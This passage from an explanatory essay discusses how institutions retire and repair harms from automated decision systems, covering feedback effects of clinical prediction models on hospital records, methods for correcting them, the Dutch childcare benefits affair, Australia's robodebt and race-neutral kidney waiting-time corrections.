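2. Reviewers look for incidents and near misses, contaminated data, procedures that still depend on the system, lost skills, and people who lost trust or access.
3. The institution opens a way to challenge past decisions, names an officer responsible for the remaining risks, makes the corrections and tells the public what went wrong.
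4. Staff archive the lessons and change the rules for buying the next system.

The steps could be in a better order. The responsible officer appears only at the tenth step, although somebody has to make sure the first nine happen. People with a grievance would also have to wait for five reviews before they could challenge a decision. An institution could name the officer and open appeals on the first day, and suspend any debt collection that relied on the system.

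A bigger obstacle is that institutions that follow the protocol would produce evidence that others could use against them in court. Frimpong acknowledges this and doesn't expect many to adopt the protocol voluntarily. He thinks it could work if regulators or large customers required it and the law protected honest reports, as it does to some extent in aviation. Without that protection, he expects only organisations with little to hide to take part. But the protection could make it harder for people to win compensation, because they may need those reports to prove their case. Frimpong reports no trial of the protocol, so it is best used as a checklist.

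### How a successful model spoils its records

A model can contaminate an institution's data even when it works as intended. Suppose a hospital's model scores 10,000 patients and flags 1,000 of them. Without extra treatment, 400 of the flagged patients would deteriorate, as would 100 of the other 9,000. Staff give the extra treatment to every flagged patient, and it prevents half of the 400 cases.

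| Measure | Without the treatment | In the hospital's records |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 400 | 200 |
| Precision (share of flags that were right) | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity (share of deteriorating patients the model flagged) | 80% | 67% |
| Share of unflagged patients who stay well | 98.9% | 98.9% |

A manager who saw precision fall from 40% to 20% might conclude that the model had broken down, even though it had helped protect 200 patients. A better treatment would lower the recorded precision further, to zero if it prevented every case.

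A model retrained on these records will estimate such patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital sends alerts only above 30%, the alerts for these patients will stop. Staff will no longer give the extra treatment, and the 200 cases it would have prevented will occur.

False alarms can distort the records in the opposite direction. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, and doctors switch from curative to palliative care in response, the patient may die and the prediction will look correct. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) simulated this with 31,269 intensive care records from a Boston hospital. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctor believed it, the simulation changed the recorded outcome to death. It then updated the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

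Researchers set one model to give false alarms for 20% of survivors at the start, and that share rose with each update. The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed because it depends only on how a model ranks patients, and the ranking stayed about the same. In another test, a model trained on the earliest records and never updated did better than one updated every year on altered records. The false alarms increased more slowly when the simulated doctors trusted the model less.

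Adam and colleagues call this a worst-case analysis. Its harshest assumption is that a patient always dies if a doctor believes a false alarm, but such deaths would be rare in most hospitals.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems to simulate doctors preventing 5% of the intensive care deaths that a model correctly predicted. After they retrained the model once and set its threshold to catch 90% of deaths, the share of survivors it correctly identified fell from 44% to 27%.

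That is a surprisingly large effect for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also assumed that doctors neglected 1% of the patients whom the model correctly cleared, and that those patients died. In a unit where a tenth of patients die, these deaths would change about as many records as the prevented deaths did. The neglected patients looked healthy, so a retrained model would have to flag many more healthy-looking patients to catch 90% of deaths.

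A second simulation by Vaid and colleagues is more relevant to removal because it shows how one model can affect the records used to train another. In it, a model predicted acute kidney injury, and doctors prevented half of the cases it correctly predicted. The records from that period included 1,074 deaths, 404 of them after a kidney injury, and the simulation changed 185 of those 404 to survivals. A mortality model trained on the affected records correctly identified 54% of survivors, compared with 63% for one trained on unaffected records. Switching off the kidney model before training the new one wouldn't have removed its effect on the records.

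Measured accuracy alone is a poor basis for removing or retraining a model that people act on. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) finds that a model can cause harm while its accuracy holds steady, and that a decline in its measured ability to tell high-risk patients from others may be a sign of benefit. Managers can't tell whether a model is helping or harming patients without knowing what staff did after each alert.

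### Getting usable data for a successor

The easiest precaution is to record every alert, along with whether staff acted on it and what treatment they gave. Without this record, anyone who later retrains the model can't tell a patient who was never in danger from one the treatment saved.

Developers can then leave the affected patients out of the next model's training data. Adam and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which records to drop, and dropping every patient the model had flagged worked best. In the example, however, this would remove all the high-risk patients, who are the most important for the next model to recognise. Only 9,000 patients would remain, of whom 100 deteriorated. Vaid and colleagues found that neither dropping affected patients nor marking them in the data fully restored performance.

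Another approach is to correct the measurements. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, derive a formula for this:

true precision = recorded precision − (effect of the model ÷ share of patients flagged)

The effect is the change in the share of all patients who deteriorate. In the example, that share fell from 5% to 3%, so the formula gives 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10), or 40%, which is correct. In practice nobody can observe the 5%, so Ansari and colleagues estimate the effect from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff give it because of the model. In their simulations, the uncorrected precision was off by about 65% when the chance of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, while the corrected figure stayed close to the true value.

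The formula relies on a good estimate of the treatment's effect, which hospitals often lack because sicker patients get more treatment. The method also applies only to yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient, and it assumes that the model influences staff only through its alerts.

The most direct solution is to withhold the alerts for a random sample of patients and see how many deteriorate. If the hospital did this for 100 of the 1,000 flagged patients, it would learn the model's true precision to within about 10 percentage points, but about 40 of them would deteriorate, some 20 more than if their alerts had been sent.

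Whether that is defensible depends on what "deteriorate" means. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) compares two systems. Scotland's SPARRA estimates each patient's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, and family doctors consider the score among other information. Chislett and colleagues think it could be acceptable to withhold some of these scores, even without asking patients, because the harm would probably be small and slow to appear. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices but give a less representative sample. Withholding scores from whole areas chosen at random would at least treat neighbours alike.

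Their other system is the Epic Sepsis Model. They call withholding its alerts a gross violation of research ethics, since sepsis can kill quickly and the patients are too ill to give proper consent. This argument assumes that the alerts help, but the results from Michigan's hospital give reason to doubt that. If nobody knows whether an alert helps, a randomized trial may be easier to defend than using it for every patient indefinitely. Ansari and colleagues object more carefully, worrying that withholding a tool could put patients at risk once clinicians have built their work around it.

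Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that a pause for everyone also gives an unbiased measurement, but leaves the staff who normally respond to the model without their usual work. A randomised trial avoids this because the team continues to treat some patients. Trials are often small, so Chen and colleagues developed a way to use the treated patients' results too, by weighting them to imitate an untreated group. In their tests, this method picked the better model more reliably than using the untreated group alone.

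Removing a system creates something close to Chen and colleagues' pause. Cases from the following months show what happens when nobody sees a score, though staff may keep some habits they learned from it. A hospital that plans to buy a successor should therefore mark the removal date in its data and train the new model mainly on later cases, or on cases from before the old model arrived if they aren't too old.

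Old records can still help in judging a system's alerts. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) compares patients just above the threshold for an alert with those just below it. The two groups are nearly alike apart from the alert, so a difference in outcomes suggests what effect the alert had. The comparison fails if clinicians can adjust the inputs to move a patient across the threshold.

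Experts can also estimate what would have happened without treatment, as they did for cardiac arrest patients in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026). Models whose predictions were closer to the experts' estimates generally gave less accurate probabilities for patients whose outcomes were known. The experts may also have been wrong, and nobody can check their estimates against what would have happened.

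### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Better data would help a hospital's next patients, but not the people already harmed by past decisions. Frimpong's second case, from the Netherlands, has a much fuller public record than Amazon's. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax agency used a self-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent childcare benefit applications. The model treated dual nationality as a sign of risk and singled out a disproportionate number of families with a migration background. A parliamentary inquiry's December 2020 report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), found that the agency had violated basic principles of the rule of law. Frimpong puts the number of families wrongly accused at about 26,000. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

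AI was only part of this affair. The model learned from data, but it only selected applications for closer examination. Officials made the accusations, and they applied the law so strictly that a parent could lose a whole year's benefit over a small mistake. A fairer model would have sent different families into the same process. Removing the model therefore couldn't have ended the affair, and it did nothing for families who were already in debt.

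The government resigned in January 2021 over the inquiry's findings. It promised at least €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but parents had to apply and officials had to work out what had happened in each case. According to Frimpong, government reports from 2021 show that fewer than half of the recognised victims had been paid. Officials were still working through cases in 2025, six years after the model went out of use.

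Frimpong reports more than 1,600 cases in which youth-protection services removed children from affected families, and he attributes these to the financial and administrative damage. The count alone doesn't show how many of these removals would have happened anyway, but no payment could undo any that resulted from a false debt.

### Robodebt

Australia's robodebt scheme was automated, but it wasn't AI in the usual sense, because its central step was division. It divided a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across 26 fortnights and compared that figure with the income the person had reported while claiming benefits. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and honestly claimed benefits during the other half would seem to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and so to owe money for the months without work.

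In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts on averaged income alone and conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. The repair then came in stages:

- In May 2020 the government announced refunds of A$721 million on 470,000 debts.
- In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class action settlement that added A$112 million.
- In July 2023 a royal commission reported that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.
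- In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

Australia's refunds were relatively quick because the agency knew who had paid what and could return most of the money without waiting for people to apply. Dutch officials had a harder job because they had to judge each family's case. But a refund doesn't cover months of worry or a loan someone took out to pay a false debt, and Australia was still settling compensation nearly six years after the method ended.

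### Waiting times for a kidney

American transplant centres have tried to repair the effects of a formula simpler than most AI systems. Doctors use the formula to estimate how well a person's kidneys filter blood, based on a blood test, age and sex. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* explains that widely used versions also included a race coefficient for Black patients, which risked overstating their kidney function and delaying their referral for a transplant.

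Patients can start to build up waiting time for a kidney transplant once their estimated kidney function falls below 20. In the 2009 version of the formula, the race coefficient raised a Black patient's estimate by about 16%. If a blood test gave an estimate of 18 for a patient who wasn't Black, the same result would give almost 21 for a Black patient of the same age and sex, whose waiting time wouldn't start.

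A new formula for estimating kidney function without using race came out in September 2021. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* reports that in June 2022 the national transplant network required centres to use race-neutral estimates for all new registrations. This replaced the faulty formula but did not help Black patients already on the list, whose waiting time might have started too late. A separate correction allowed centres to recalculate these patients' old results and restore the waiting time they had lost.

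*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* examined how this had worked at one transplant centre by April 2024. Of its Black patients, 274 were eligible for a correction:

| What happened | Patients |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| Lacked the necessary laboratory records | 104 |
| Had already received a transplant | 26 |
| Had left the list | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

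The 109 patients gained 2.7 years on average, and one gained 21 years. Half of them gained less than 1.7 years, so a few very large corrections raised the average. These figures come from a single centre and don't show how many patients got a transplant sooner as a result. Moving some patients up a waiting list moves others down, since the correction doesn't increase the supply of kidneys.

Among the 213 patients who were alive, still listed and without a transplant, nearly half got no waiting time back because the centre couldn't document their earlier test results, while slightly more had their time corrected. Patients who got no time back were more likely to have only recent tests from dialysis, which were probably done too late to show when their kidney function first fell below the threshold.

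The correction was possible because the formula is short and public, so anyone with an old test result can recalculate the estimate. To do the same for a machine-learning system, an institution has to keep the inputs to each decision. After installing a replacement, it can run past cases through the new model and look for decisions that would have been different. A person should then review those cases, since the new model can be wrong too.

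### Checking everyone or waiting for applications

The benefits office faces the same choice between finding the people it harmed and waiting for them to apply. Suppose its system was faulty for four years and flagged 20,000 claims in that time, 16,000 of them honest, and the office withheld payment on all 20,000. Rechecking every file would take 6,667 hours at 20 minutes each, or a little over four reviewers working for a year. If the office waited for people to apply and a quarter did, the work would take 1,667 hours, but about 12,000 honest claimants would get nothing.

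People who don't apply may have moved, have trouble reading official letters or want nothing more to do with the office, and some of them may have suffered the most. It would be fairer for the office to check every file, starting with the claimants who went longest without payment, and to pay the clear cases straight away. It should budget for this before removing the system, because the money and the staff who remember the old cases may be hard to find later.
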